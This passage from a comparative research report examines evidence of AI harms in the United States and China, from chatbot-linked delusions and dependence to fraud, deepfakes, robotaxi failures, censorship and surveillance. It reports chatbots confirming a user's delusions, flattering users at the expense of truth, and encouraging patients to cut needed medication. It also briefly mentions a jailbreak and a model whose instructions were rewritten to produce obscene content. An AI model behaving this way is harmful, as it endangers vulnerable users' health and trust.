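Her relapse supports that caution. Three months later she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and slept badly during a trip, and the delusions came back. ChatGPT, by then running on GPT-5, did little to encourage them, and she found it "much harder to manipulate".

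A second case has fewer competing explanations. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He used ChatGPT intensely for eight weeks, first for his master's thesis and then for personal matters. He came to believe that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed this belief. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

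Even so, mania often first appears around that age, and talking to a chatbot day and night can be an early symptom. The case does show that such delusions also occur outside the United States.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarizes accounts that The New York Times collected from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions grew after long conversations with chatbots. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies, including two whose chatbot use had intensified their delusions before the crime. Clinicians also described benefits, such as patients using chatbots to practice skills learned in therapy.

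These clinicians spoke to a reporter because they had something to report, so their accounts cannot show how common such cases are. The accounts also overlap with the published cases. One clinician described a health worker who took medicine for attention deficit disorder and came to believe that her dead brother was reaching her through "digital footprints". She is almost certainly Ms. A, so adding the survey to the published cases would count her twice.

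Vanderbilt's own records come closer to giving a rate. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians there noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, so they searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care. Lee's *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (2026) reports that the team looked for AI-related words in notes from December 2022 to April 2026, kept the patients with a psychosis diagnosis, and read the notes of the 73 who remained.

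They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total. The chatbot had amplified distorted beliefs that 18 of them already held. Only three had no symptoms until the chatbot apparently set them off. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 patients who used chatbots for everyday purposes. People in a first episode may be more vulnerable, or doctors may ask them more about what they have been doing.

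The Danish record search found worsened delusions in 11 of nearly 54,000 patients, or about 0.02%. That is close to Vanderbilt's figure, considering how different the two health systems are. But both teams could find only patients whose doctors had mentioned a chatbot in writing, so both figures are probably too low.

### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that would be about 630,000 people. (Becker's gives the period as a month, which would make the weekly number smaller.)

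This figure covers users worldwide, so it is not an American rate. It is based on signs in conversations, which no doctor has confirmed by examining the user. It also includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so it can't show how many became ill because of ChatGPT. The Danish researchers' figure for all patients harmed by chatbots is coincidentally also 0.07%, but it is a share of psychiatric patients.

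### Dependence and AI therapy in China

The best Chinese evidence is about dependence. In July and August 2025, a team led by Sun Hongyan of the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed 8,563 pupils in seven provinces and cities. 人民日报's *15岁女生因情绪问题就医，反复提到“至关重要的朋友”，竟然是AI？* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's main newspaper, gives the fullest account of the results.

| Answer | Share |
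|---|---|
| Has used generative AI | 61.7% of pupils |
| Confides in AI instead of people when troubled | 46.4% of pupils who use AI |
| Uses AI to chat or say what is on their mind | 35.2% |
| Wants to chat only with AI, not with real people | 21.5% |
| Family has no rules about AI | 67.9% |

The 46.4% figure is a share of AI users, or about 29% of all pupils surveyed, but China Newsweek reported it as nearly half of the pupils. More children also said they confided in AI when troubled than said they used it to chat or talk about their feelings, which is odd. They may have answered the first question by agreeing with a statement and the second by choosing from a list, and people often agree with statements they are shown. The survey shows that confiding in AI is common among Chinese children, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

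Zheng Yi, a child psychiatrist at Beijing Anding Hospital, told China Newsweek that about 70% of the hospital's adolescent patients were addicted to the internet to some degree, and that 20% to 30% of those were hooked on chatting with AI, which would be 14% to 21% of all its adolescent patients. This isn't comparable to Vanderbilt's 0.013%, because Zheng was estimating dependence among teenagers at a specialist hospital, while the Vanderbilt team counted worsened psychosis among patients of all kinds.

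Most of these patients are between 12 and 16, and parents usually bring them in for anxiety or depression. Zheng thinks attachment to AI and the existing illness make each other worse, but he does not regard the attachment as a separate illness. He told 凤凰网科技 that conversations with a chatbot can confirm, step by step, a child's existing belief that life is worthless. Some of his patients react as if to a breakup when the AI stops talking to them. He said his patients mostly used Doubao while young people abroad mostly used ChatGPT, and that the two had the same problems.

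Sixth Tone's *We Need to Talk About AI* describes similar experiences in two adults with depression, identified by pseudonyms. Wei Bo has spent up to 12 hours a day talking to ChatGPT. He has stopped seeing doctors and feels he no longer needs his medicine. Xiao Yun shared her depression diary with Doubao, which praised her relentlessly and blamed her husband for every argument. Both say they are doing better, and Xiao's doctor has reduced her medication, so their cases are clearer evidence of heavy reliance than of harm.

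Wei lives in China but used an American chatbot, so Chinese safeguards on Doubao or DeepSeek could not have protected him.

Doubao's tendency to side with Xiao is an example of *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of truth or safety. The Carrier suit similarly alleges that ChatGPT criticized Alice's partner. A chatbot receives only the user's account of a quarrel, and in both countries it may gain the user's trust by taking their side. The consequences can vary greatly, depending on how ill the user is and what the chatbot suggests next.

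AI systems also give users psychological labels. 正面AI's *“我想听什么，AI就说什么，那为什么不可以呢？”* (2026) draws on a journalist's interviews with dozens of Chinese-speaking users and seven counsellors. Almost all the users had asked an AI system what kind of person they were. The systems gave different people strikingly similar answers, most often that they were "highly sensitive", and gave some users terms such as avoidant personality or autism spectrum disorder. One woman found a vague feeling easier to handle once it had a name. A counsellor objected that professionals seldom label clients this way, because two people with the same label can be affected to very different degrees.

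### Medical advice

The most similar cases in the two countries involve medicine. A 57-year-old kidney transplant patient in a small city in eastern China began consulting DeepSeek in February 2025. Seeing her specialist took a two-day round trip for an appointment of about three minutes, while DeepSeek answered her questions for hours. At DeepSeek's suggestion, she cut her daily dose of immunosuppressants, which stop the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, and started taking green tea extract.

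Two American kidney specialists who read parts of the conversations found serious errors. Joel Topf said one treatment DeepSeek proposed for her anemia could raise the risk of cancer. Melanie Hoenig said it had suggested the wrong blood tests and confused her original disease with a rare one. DeepSeek had also told her repeatedly to see a real doctor, but she came to feel that she didn't need to. There is no report that the lower dose injured her.

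Bowen Wan's parents describe a similar exchange that ended in her death. According to APPSO's *31岁华人女工程师之死，和ChatGPT的“致命”建议* (2026), which draws on the New York Times, her parents went through more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT and found 158 mentions of reducing her medication. Her last message, on 11 February 2026, was about a headache, and ChatGPT told her that the headache was not dangerous and was a necessary part of recovery. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of the 158 mentions set off an alert.

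In both accounts, one involving a Chinese model and the other an American one, the chatbot supported taking less of a drug that the patient needed. The Chinese conversations have had an expert review. No court has yet ruled on the American claims, though the medical examiner found too little of the epilepsy drug in Wan's body. Doctors have confirmed harm from a chatbot's advice in at least one other case, cited by Pierre and colleagues, in which a patient developed psychosis after taking sodium bromide.

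### Looking for Chinese deaths and diagnoses

Chinese-language web searches found no Chinese death linked to a chatbot, no police or court case over a suicide, and no clinical report of a Chinese patient whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced. The searches instead returned American cases, such as Garcia's suit, and coverage of foreign research, such as The Paper's *与AI互动或加重初发精神病患者症状* (2026), on the Vanderbilt study.

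This is weak evidence that no such cases exist. The searches were brief, with only three queries on psychosis, and did not cover medical journals, police records or court records, where such a case would be most likely to appear.

凤凰网科技's article is somewhat better evidence, because its reporters spoke to psychiatrists specifically about "AI psychosis". The psychiatrists described how a chatbot can deepen delusions but gave no Chinese example. A doctor as prominent as Zheng would be well placed to hear of a Chinese case, but he might have kept a patient's story private, or the reporters might have left it out.

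The BBC's October 2026 report on AI partners does not fill the gap either. Južne vesti's *Zabavljanje sa AI partnerima* (2026), a Serbian version of the report, opens with a young man who posted a farewell on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in early 2024. Douyin's suicide-prevention team alerted five police stations, and officers found him in a park in time. Nothing in that account links his distress to a chatbot. The rescue suggests that in China a crisis may be recorded in a platform's files or a police report without ever reaching a court.

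Chinese officials talk about dependence on chatbots. People's Daily (人民日报) reported on a 15-year-old psychiatric patient whose "crucial friend" turned out to be an AI system, and Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported concern about young users alongside the new companion rules. Those rules require companies to intervene when a user is in extreme distress, so regulators evidently thought a crisis possible, although they may have learned of the danger from the American cases. The press can therefore cover psychological harm from domestic chatbots, at least when no one has died.

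### Judging each harm

| Harm | United States | China | Confidence that it occurs in both | Can rates be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | At least 18 suits against OpenAI by June 2026, plus others | No public case found | Low to moderate | No |
| Delusion | A detailed clinical case and hospital records | No case found | Moderate | No, but hospital records could make it possible |
| Dependence | Clinicians' accounts and surveys | A large survey of pupils and clinicians' accounts | High | No, because the surveys asked different questions |
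| Sexual content for minors | Allegations in lawsuits | A regulator's action and parents' accounts | Fairly high | No |
| Bad medical advice | Wan's messages, as her parents describe them | A patient's conversations, which specialists reviewed | High | No |

The likelihood that a chatbot has contributed to a suicide in China depends partly on whether the American allegations are right. Under the earlier assumptions about exposure, if the Chinese harm rate were a tenth of the American one, there would be an average of 2.7 Chinese cases that an American family would have sued over, and the chance of at least one would be about 93%. If chatbots contributed in only half of the American cases, that chance would fall to 74%. A Chinese case therefore probably exists if the American suits are mostly sound. If they are mostly unsound, there is much less difference between the countries to explain.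 In either case, a Chinese death is not an established fact.

**Delusion.** If 0.07% of Doubao's 382 million monthly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be about 267,000 people. A tenth of that share would still be almost 27,000. Some Chinese models readily go along with delusional users in tests, and clinical cases have occurred outside the United States, so the cause is probably not purely American. It is very likely that at least one Chinese chatbot has made a user's delusions worse. But Doubao's behavior in such conversations is unknown, and no Chinese patient has been identified.

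The Chinese evidence on dependence is at least as good as the American evidence. Pierre and colleagues cite a survey in which up to a third of teenagers found chatbot conversations more satisfying than human ones. Among the Chinese pupils, 21.5% wanted to chat only with AI. These numbers don't show that American teenagers are more dependent, because someone can find chatbot conversations more satisfying and still want to talk to people. Researchers could settle the question cheaply by giving the same questionnaire to children of the same ages in both countries.

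The better-documented case of chatbots sending sexual content to minors is in China. The Shanghai regulator acted against Zhumengdao over messages to users who had said they were ten, and parents told China Newsweek that their children might come across sexual content when chatting with AI. In the United States, Garcia alleges in her complaint that a chatbot had sexual conversations with her son, but no court has tested this. That doesn't mean the problem is worse in China, because a regulator that summons companies produces official findings, while a lawsuit that settles does not. A fairer comparison would use test accounts registered to children on the leading companion apps in both countries and count how often the chatbots respond sexually.

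**Bad medical advice.** The kidney patient's case shows that a Chinese chatbot can give dangerous advice and that a patient may follow it. Wan's parents make a similar claim about ChatGPT, with much graver consequences. Two cases can't show in which country this happens more often, and the outcomes may have differed more because of the patients' illnesses than because of the chatbots. Hospitals in both countries could find out more by asking every patient who has changed a dose without a doctor's approval whether a chatbot suggested it.

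## Other harms in the two countries

Most AI harms don't arise from conversations with chatbots. Comparing fraud, job losses, vehicle accidents, censorship and surveillance also requires a documented case and a count or rate from each country, but which country has better records depends on the harm. The United States publishes more about fraud and crashes, while China has more court rulings on workers replaced by AI. Researchers can test AI products for censorship directly, so that comparison depends less on press coverage.

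### Fraud

The best American figure comes from public complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) applies the label loosely, to any complaint that refers to AI. It could therefore include a complaint about a scammer who promised profits from an AI trading program but used no AI, and it would miss one from a victim who never realized that a voice on the phone was synthetic. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks its figures may be too low.

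About 83% of the AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia, so the victim, the criminal and the AI developer may be in three different countries. The center also accepts complaints from abroad, including 1,030 from China in 2025, so its totals are not limited to the United States.

Chinese police solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China solves 258,000 telecom, online fraud cases in 2025* (2026). The FBI center received about four times as many complaints, but that ratio means little because a solved case may involve many victims and one American victim may file several complaints. The Chinese figure also doesn't show how many cases involved AI.

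Yang (2026) reports in *Telecom, online fraud cases continue to fall, but vigilance urged* that telecom and online fraud cases in China had fallen year on year for eight consecutive months. AI fraud may still have grown if it made up a larger share of the smaller total.

Chinese police count some AI crimes. Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026) quotes Jiang Guoli, head of the national Criminal Investigation Bureau, as saying that police investigated over 170 cases of AI-generated rumors in the first half of the year. The article gives no number for AI fraud.

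Individual Chinese fraud cases are easier to find. A man in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get past a financial platform's facial recognition. He broke into 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan (about $2,200), and a court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison, according to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025). In Qingdao, police broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 videos of moving faces, which fraudsters used to register false accounts, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026).

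In both Chinese cases, fraudsters used AI to deceive another computer system, while many of the scams in the American data work by winning a person's trust. This difference may reflect how widely Chinese services use faces to check identity, but two cases are too few to tell. AI-assisted fraud clearly happens in both countries, but their losses per person can't be compared because only the United States has published a total.

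### Sexual deepfakes

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in April 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. James Strahler of Ohio was the first person convicted under it. He used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models to make over 700 images for a website dedicated to child sexual abuse material, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026).

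404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that investigators found more than 3,000 abuse images on his devices, some real and some AI-generated, and that a judge sentenced him to 15 years. His crimes also included cyberstalking and threats of violence, so the sentence is a poor guide to what a court would impose for a deepfake alone. The Justice Department has since announced two more arrests over an alleged scheme to make and distribute deepfake pornography. Michigan Public cites experts who warn that such cases are getting harder to prosecute.

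The best-documented Chinese cases concern obscenity. A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, sentenced six developers to prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Their leader, a former programmer at a large game company, had rewritten an AI model's standing instructions so that it would produce sexual text and pictures for paying users. According to 法治日报 (Legal Daily, 2026), the service generated over 370,000 still images and brought in about $24,000. In a random sample of 12,500 images, examiners judged more than 9,000 to be obscene.

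On 3 December 2026, a Shanghai appeal court upheld the sentences of two developers of AlienChat, a companion app with about 116,000 registered users. One was sentenced to four years and the other to eighteen months. Examiners found that 3,618 of 12,495 sampled stretches of conversation with 150 paying users were obscene (扬子晚报 [Yangtse Evening Post], 2026). The case was based on text and involved no deepfakes.

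These convictions aren't directly comparable to Strahler's. The American law is about identifiable victims, while a Chinese obscenity charge doesn't depend on whether a picture shows a real person or whether that person consented. An American company could probably offer adults much of what AlienChat offered without committing a crime, so a count of convictions would make China look worse partly because more conduct is illegal there.

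The defendants in the two countries also had different roles. Strahler used other companies' AI systems, while the Chinese defendants had built services. The Yuyao court rejected the argument that users had caused the images by typing requests, because the developers controlled the framework in which users could type.

The number of images is a weak measure of harm. The judge in Yuyao told 法治日报 that courts should give less weight to totals that are high only because AI can produce pictures in bulk. A better measure would be the number of people who appear in sexual images without their consent. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove such images after a valid request, and totals of those requests would help estimate that number in the United States. China would need to collect the same figure from its own platforms.

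### Jobs

In Hangzhou, a technology company automated a senior employee's job and fired him after he refused a demotion. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published its ruling in his favor in April 2026. *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company had to pay him more than 260,000 yuan, or about $38,000.

The deciding question in the case was whether the company had legal grounds to end the employment contract. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a major change in circumstances has made it impossible to carry out. Fortune (2026) reports that the court found neither such a change nor business trouble such as downsizing. The company had chosen to use AI, and the court said in a separate statement that companies may not unilaterally lay off employees or cut their pay because of technological progress.

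A court in Guangzhou reached the same result for a graphic designer surnamed Wei, whose work AI had taken over after more than three years. His employer paid him 41,000 yuan, about $6,000, and cited "major changes in objective circumstances". Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that courts and arbitration panels in several other cities have also sided with workers.

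These rulings make replacing a worker more expensive, but they don't forbid it. China's Labor Contract Law generally sets compensation for unlawful dismissal at twice the normal severance, and an employer may decide that the savings are worth it. The rulings also help only people who already have a job, so they don't apply when a company stops hiring junior designers.

In almost every American state, by contrast, an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that the law or a contract doesn't forbid, and replacing a worker with cheaper AI is normally lawful. Large employers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, whatever the cause. An American in Wei's position would generally have no case, so researchers would find no ruling. A larger number of Chinese rulings is therefore not evidence that AI has displaced more workers in China.

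In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the records of a large American payroll company. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. This relative decline doesn't measure how many people AI replaced, and other changes in those industries may explain part of it.

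Michigan Public reports that Chinese companies are adopting AI on a much larger scale than American ones. If so, more Chinese workers may be at risk, but estimates of business adoption in China vary too widely to support a figure. Repeating the payroll study with Chinese data would be much more informative than collecting more rulings.

### Driverless taxis and driver assistance

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers waited for hours. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, found no reports of injuries, though videos showed that other drivers had rear-ended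 some of the taxis.

After a Baidu outage, the Chinese government suspended new licenses for driverless vehicles and told local authorities to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). In a similar failure in the United States, several Waymo taxis stalled during a power cut in San Francisco in late 2025 and left passengers stranded, according to The Edge Singapore.

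By October 2025, Baidu's cars had driven more than 140 million kilometers (87 million miles) without a safety operator, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. Dividing by that mileage gives a rough failure rate of about 0.01 per million miles if the Wuhan failure counts as one event, or about 1.1 if each of the 100 cars counts separately.

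Neither number is a real failure rate, since the cars kept driving after October and may have had other faults. The hundredfold difference still shows why the unit matters, because a software fault can stop a whole fleet at once, while a tired driver endangers one car.

Crashes are harder to compare. NHTSA publishes American crash reports without adjusting them for distance. Waymo publishes data on both its crashes and its mileage. By its own analysis, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million driverless miles to September 2025 than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Calculating a crash rate for Baidu would require a count of crashes over the distance it reports.

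Driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human remains responsible, has contributed to deaths in both countries. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman while a driver was using its Autopilot system. In March 2025 three students died when a Xiaomi SU7 hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province. Xiaomi said its driver-assistance system had been on until seconds before the impact.

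Chinese media covered the Xiaomi crash widely, which shows that news of a death involving a prominent Chinese company's automated system can come out. But chatbot deaths could still be missing from Chinese news because a conversation with Doubao has no witnesses, unlike a car burning on a public road.

People who post about accidents in China also take a legal risk. In August 2026 police publicized the case of a man in Yangzhou who they said had made up a claim that a self-driving vehicle hit a street cleaner. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) lists it among 14 cases, most of which ended in administrative penalties.

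*China's MPS handles over 36,000 cyber-related cases so far this year* (Du, 2026) reports that Chinese police had dealt with more than 11,000 cases of online rumors by mid-September, including rumors about accidents. Punishing false claims may be justified, but it can discourage witnesses of real accidents from speaking up if they can't prove what they saw. The effect is probably strongest for minor crashes, which leave little other evidence.

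### Political censorship

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The testers set their accounts' location to New York and the language to simplified Chinese. None of the chatbots gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 while in prison. When DeepSeek began to list Chinese Nobel laureates and reached the letters "Liu", the whole answer disappeared.

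According to RSF's *Controlling information in the age of AI*, DeepSeek refused to answer most often of the three chatbots, while Ernie and Qwen tended to give longer and sometimes misleading answers. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, "baseless speculation".

Questions in English, French and Japanese got almost the same answers as questions in Chinese. By contrast, in the China Media Project's test of conversations about suicide, a jailbreak worked only in English. Chinese developers may have applied their political controls more evenly across languages than their safety controls, but both tests are too small to confirm this.

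The censorship extended to public health. In July 2025, during a scandal over the lead poisoning of hundreds of children, DeepSeek answered questions with assurances that the government was already investigating, but wouldn't identify who was responsible. Such answers also make it harder for people to learn about other harms.

Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, gave identical questions to two American chatbots (ChatGPT and Claude) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Ernie and Doubao). Few of the safety tests covered these Chinese chatbots.

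| Question | Chinese chatbots | American chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| What was the Tiananmen Square protest? | Refused or changed the subject | Described the protest and the military crackdown |
| Why is Xi Jinping consolidating power? | Refused | Explained several possible reasons |
| Why does the Communist Party suppress dissent? | Answered, but denied or justified it | Gave the Party's reasons and, in Claude's case, its critics' objections |
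| How has the Party improved living standards? | Praised its record | ChatGPT praised its record, and Claude added problems such as pollution |

The Chinese chatbots answered many political questions, as long as the answer could support the official position. Counting only refusals would therefore understate the distortion. Zhang also found that the American chatbots were sometimes negative about China, so they weren't a neutral standard.

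Both tests deliberately chose sensitive subjects, so they show what Chinese chatbots withhold but not how often ordinary users are affected. Someone who uses Doubao only for everyday requests, such as recipes, may never notice. The evidence for this harm is still much stronger than for most of the others, because the same pattern appeared in two separate tests and across several companies, and Chinese law requires chatbots to withhold such information.

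American models also have political restrictions. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models from DeepSeek and five American companies to write political criticism, such as flyers for protests against national leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14% of requests about five freer countries, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*.

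Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. The testers worked from Australia, where the flyers would have been legal. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so American companies can evidently avoid this problem.

### How training data carries a harm across a border

Osmonbekov describes a study in *Nature* that traced another route by which Chinese censorship can reach American models. The route has four steps.

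1. Chinese authorities coordinate what news outlets publish, so similar political text appears in many places.
2. Developers collect training text from the web and pick up this material. The researchers examined CulturaX, an open dataset used for training, and identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in it.
3. A model learns the wording and the associations. Several versions of GPT and Claude could reproduce distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates between 3% and nearly 10%.
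4. Someone asks a political question in Chinese, and the model draws on what it learned from Chinese text. The answer carries no sign of where the opinion came from.

To test the third step, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model that had seen little or no Chinese state media. After only 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, the retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, while the original had called it an autocracy.

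The researchers couldn't retrain the commercial models, so they asked each model the same questions in Chinese and in English. If language made no difference, the Chinese answer should have been more favorable about half the time.

| Model | How often the Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
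| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |

The experiment with Llama shows that state media in training data can cause such a slant, but not how much of the gap in GPT-4o or Claude Opus comes from that source. People who write in Chinese may hold more favorable views for other reasons, and a model would learn those views too.

However, a wider check across 37 countries supports the general idea. Countries with less press freedom tended to get more favorable descriptions in their main language than in English. Neither this study nor the Oversight Board's shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models.

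Describing this harm would require a label for the origin of the training data, in addition to the developer's country and the user's country. A student in Toronto who asks ChatGPT about Xi Jinping in Chinese may get a slanted answer, although Chinese law applies to neither the student nor the American developer. Slants from American media could also enter Chinese models through English training text.

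Chinese censorship can reach American users more directly through open-weight models. Some answers in DeepSeek's app disappear after the model has started to write them, which suggests that a separate filter deletes them. An American company that runs the downloaded model on its own servers avoids that filter but keeps whatever the model learned in training. Its customers might get an answer about Liu Xiaobo but still get the Chinese government's view of Taiwan.

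### Surveillance

Chinese police openly describe some of their AI systems. 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reports on one used to prevent fraud, which detects patterns such as frequent video calls from strangers, silent calls and repeated attempts to capture someone's face. The system then alerts local officers, who warn the likely victim. This may save people money, but it presumably also requires information about the calls of many people who aren't suspected of anything.

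The gravest known abuse took place in Xinjiang, where police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag people for investigation. The system combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official files. Human Rights Watch analyzed the police app in 2019 and found that lawful behavior, such as using an unusual amount of electricity, could draw police attention.

Leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps for what they called education and training. Parts of the platform seem to have followed fixed rules, so AI in the narrow sense may not have flagged all of these people. Officials decided to detain them, and the software helped them do so on that scale.

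In the United States, the best-documented abuse is wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020 because software had matched his driver's license photo to a blurry image of a shoplifter. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a match alone. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had found at least eight such wrongful arrests nationwide.

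The true American number is probably higher, because police don't always tell defendants that they used the technology. But thousands of cases would have to be missing from the count for it to approach the figure for a single week in Xinjiang. Wrongful arrests from mistaken matches may well happen in China too. The leaks from Xinjiang reveal a policy of mass detention, but they can't show how often ordinary police elsewhere in the country arrest the wrong person.

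Both countries limit surveillance by law. In the United States, the limits come from the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and from state and city rules, and some cities have barred their police from using facial recognition. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows cameras and identity recognition in public places only where public security requires them, and calls for clear signs. This restrains shops and housing estates more than the police, who have wide freedom to decide what public security requires. An American defendant can also challenge the police in an independent court, as Williams did.

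### Sorting the harms

Fraud, vehicle crashes and mistaken facial recognition matches are better documented in the United States than in China, and the only clear reason is that American records are more open. The FBI publishes complaint totals, NHTSA publishes crash reports, and lawsuits reveal police errors. Better documentation does not show that these harms are more common in the United States.

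The pattern is reversed for jobs, because Chinese law gives replaced workers a reason to sue. Sexual deepfakes are a mixed case, since American law identifies victims, while the Chinese prosecutions were for obscenity.

Based on the evidence, two harms occur mainly in China and none occur mainly in the United States. Suicides linked to chatbots come closest to being concentrated in the United States, but it is unknown what share of such cases in China is reported.

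| Where the evidence places it | Harm | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries | AI-assisted fraud | 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025 | Cases in Nanjing and Qingdao, but no total |
| Both countries | Illegal AI-made sexual images | Strahler's conviction, with identifiable victims | Six developers convicted in Yuyao, for obscenity |
| Both countries | Failures of driverless taxis | Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco | At least 100 Apollo Go cars stalled in Wuhan |
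| Both countries | Deaths involving driver assistance | A jury verdict against Tesla | The Xiaomi crash in Anhui |
| Mainly China | Political censorship by chatbots | Some refusals, and a slant in Chinese-language answers | Refusals and official positions across companies, as the law requires |
| Mainly China | Mass detention with the help of surveillance software | No comparable case | 15,683 people in one week in Xinjiang |
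| Cannot be placed | Total job losses from AI | A relative fall in young workers' employment | Court rulings, but no measure of displacement |
| Cannot be placed | Crashes per driverless mile | Waymo's own analysis | Baidu's distance, without a matching crash count |
| Cannot be placed | Wrongful arrests from false matches | At least eight by January 2025 | No count |
| Cannot be placed | Suicides linked to chatbots | At least 18 suits against OpenAI by June 2026, plus others | No public case found |

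## Finding the cause of a difference

If better data showed that chatbots contribute to fewer deaths per user in China, Chinese law would be only one of several possible reasons, and some of the others have little to do with AI.

| Possible cause | How it could make chatbot deaths rarer in China | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Companies must test their models, restrict minors and respond to crises | The rules written for companion chatbots date only from July 2026 |
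| Product design | Chinese chatbots flatter users less or send them for help sooner | Tests show larger differences within each country than between them |
| Business model | Chinese companies depend less on long emotional conversations | Some earn most of their income from companion apps |
| Public attitudes | People in China trust chatbots less with personal matters | Surveys find more enthusiasm for AI in China |
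| Family and health systems | Relatives step in sooner, or a crisis is less likely to be fatal | Poor access to doctors can push people toward chatbots |
| Timing of adoption | Heavy use began later in China | Hundreds of millions of people there now use chatbots |

These causes can work together, as when a law reduces harm by making a company redesign its product. Crediting the law requires showing that the company would not have made the change anyway.

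Access to guns could greatly affect a comparison of suicides linked to chatbots. More than half of American suicides involve a gun, while Chinese civilians can rarely own one. The same dangerous conversation with a chatbot could therefore be more likely to end in death in the United States. Comparing hospital visits for self-harm as well as deaths would help separate the effect of chatbots from the effect of guns.

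China also has older rules on children's screen use. Singer and Sheehan note that minors face tight limits on video games and may not use their phones at school. If these rules leave teenagers less time to confide in a chatbot, some of the credit for any reduction in harm belongs to them rather than to AI regulation.

Late adoption in China could explain much of the difference in the early cases. When Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, few people in China had used a chatbot for long. Doubao had 26 million monthly users that May, about a fifteenth of its total two years later. The Star's *Chinese AI social media apps see demand rise in overseas markets* (2024) reported that Chinese companies' social AI apps were growing faster abroad than at home. This explanation has weakened since, as AI social apps have become widely used in China. *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot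 Design* (Sofi, 2026) cites an estimate that they had 70.3 million active users there by November 2025.

Attitudes to AI probably have the opposite effect. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The Chinese respondents were more urban and educated than China's population, but the gap is very large. People who trust AI may follow its advice more readily, which would increase harm. Their families may also be slower to suspect a chatbot after a death, which would reduce reporting.

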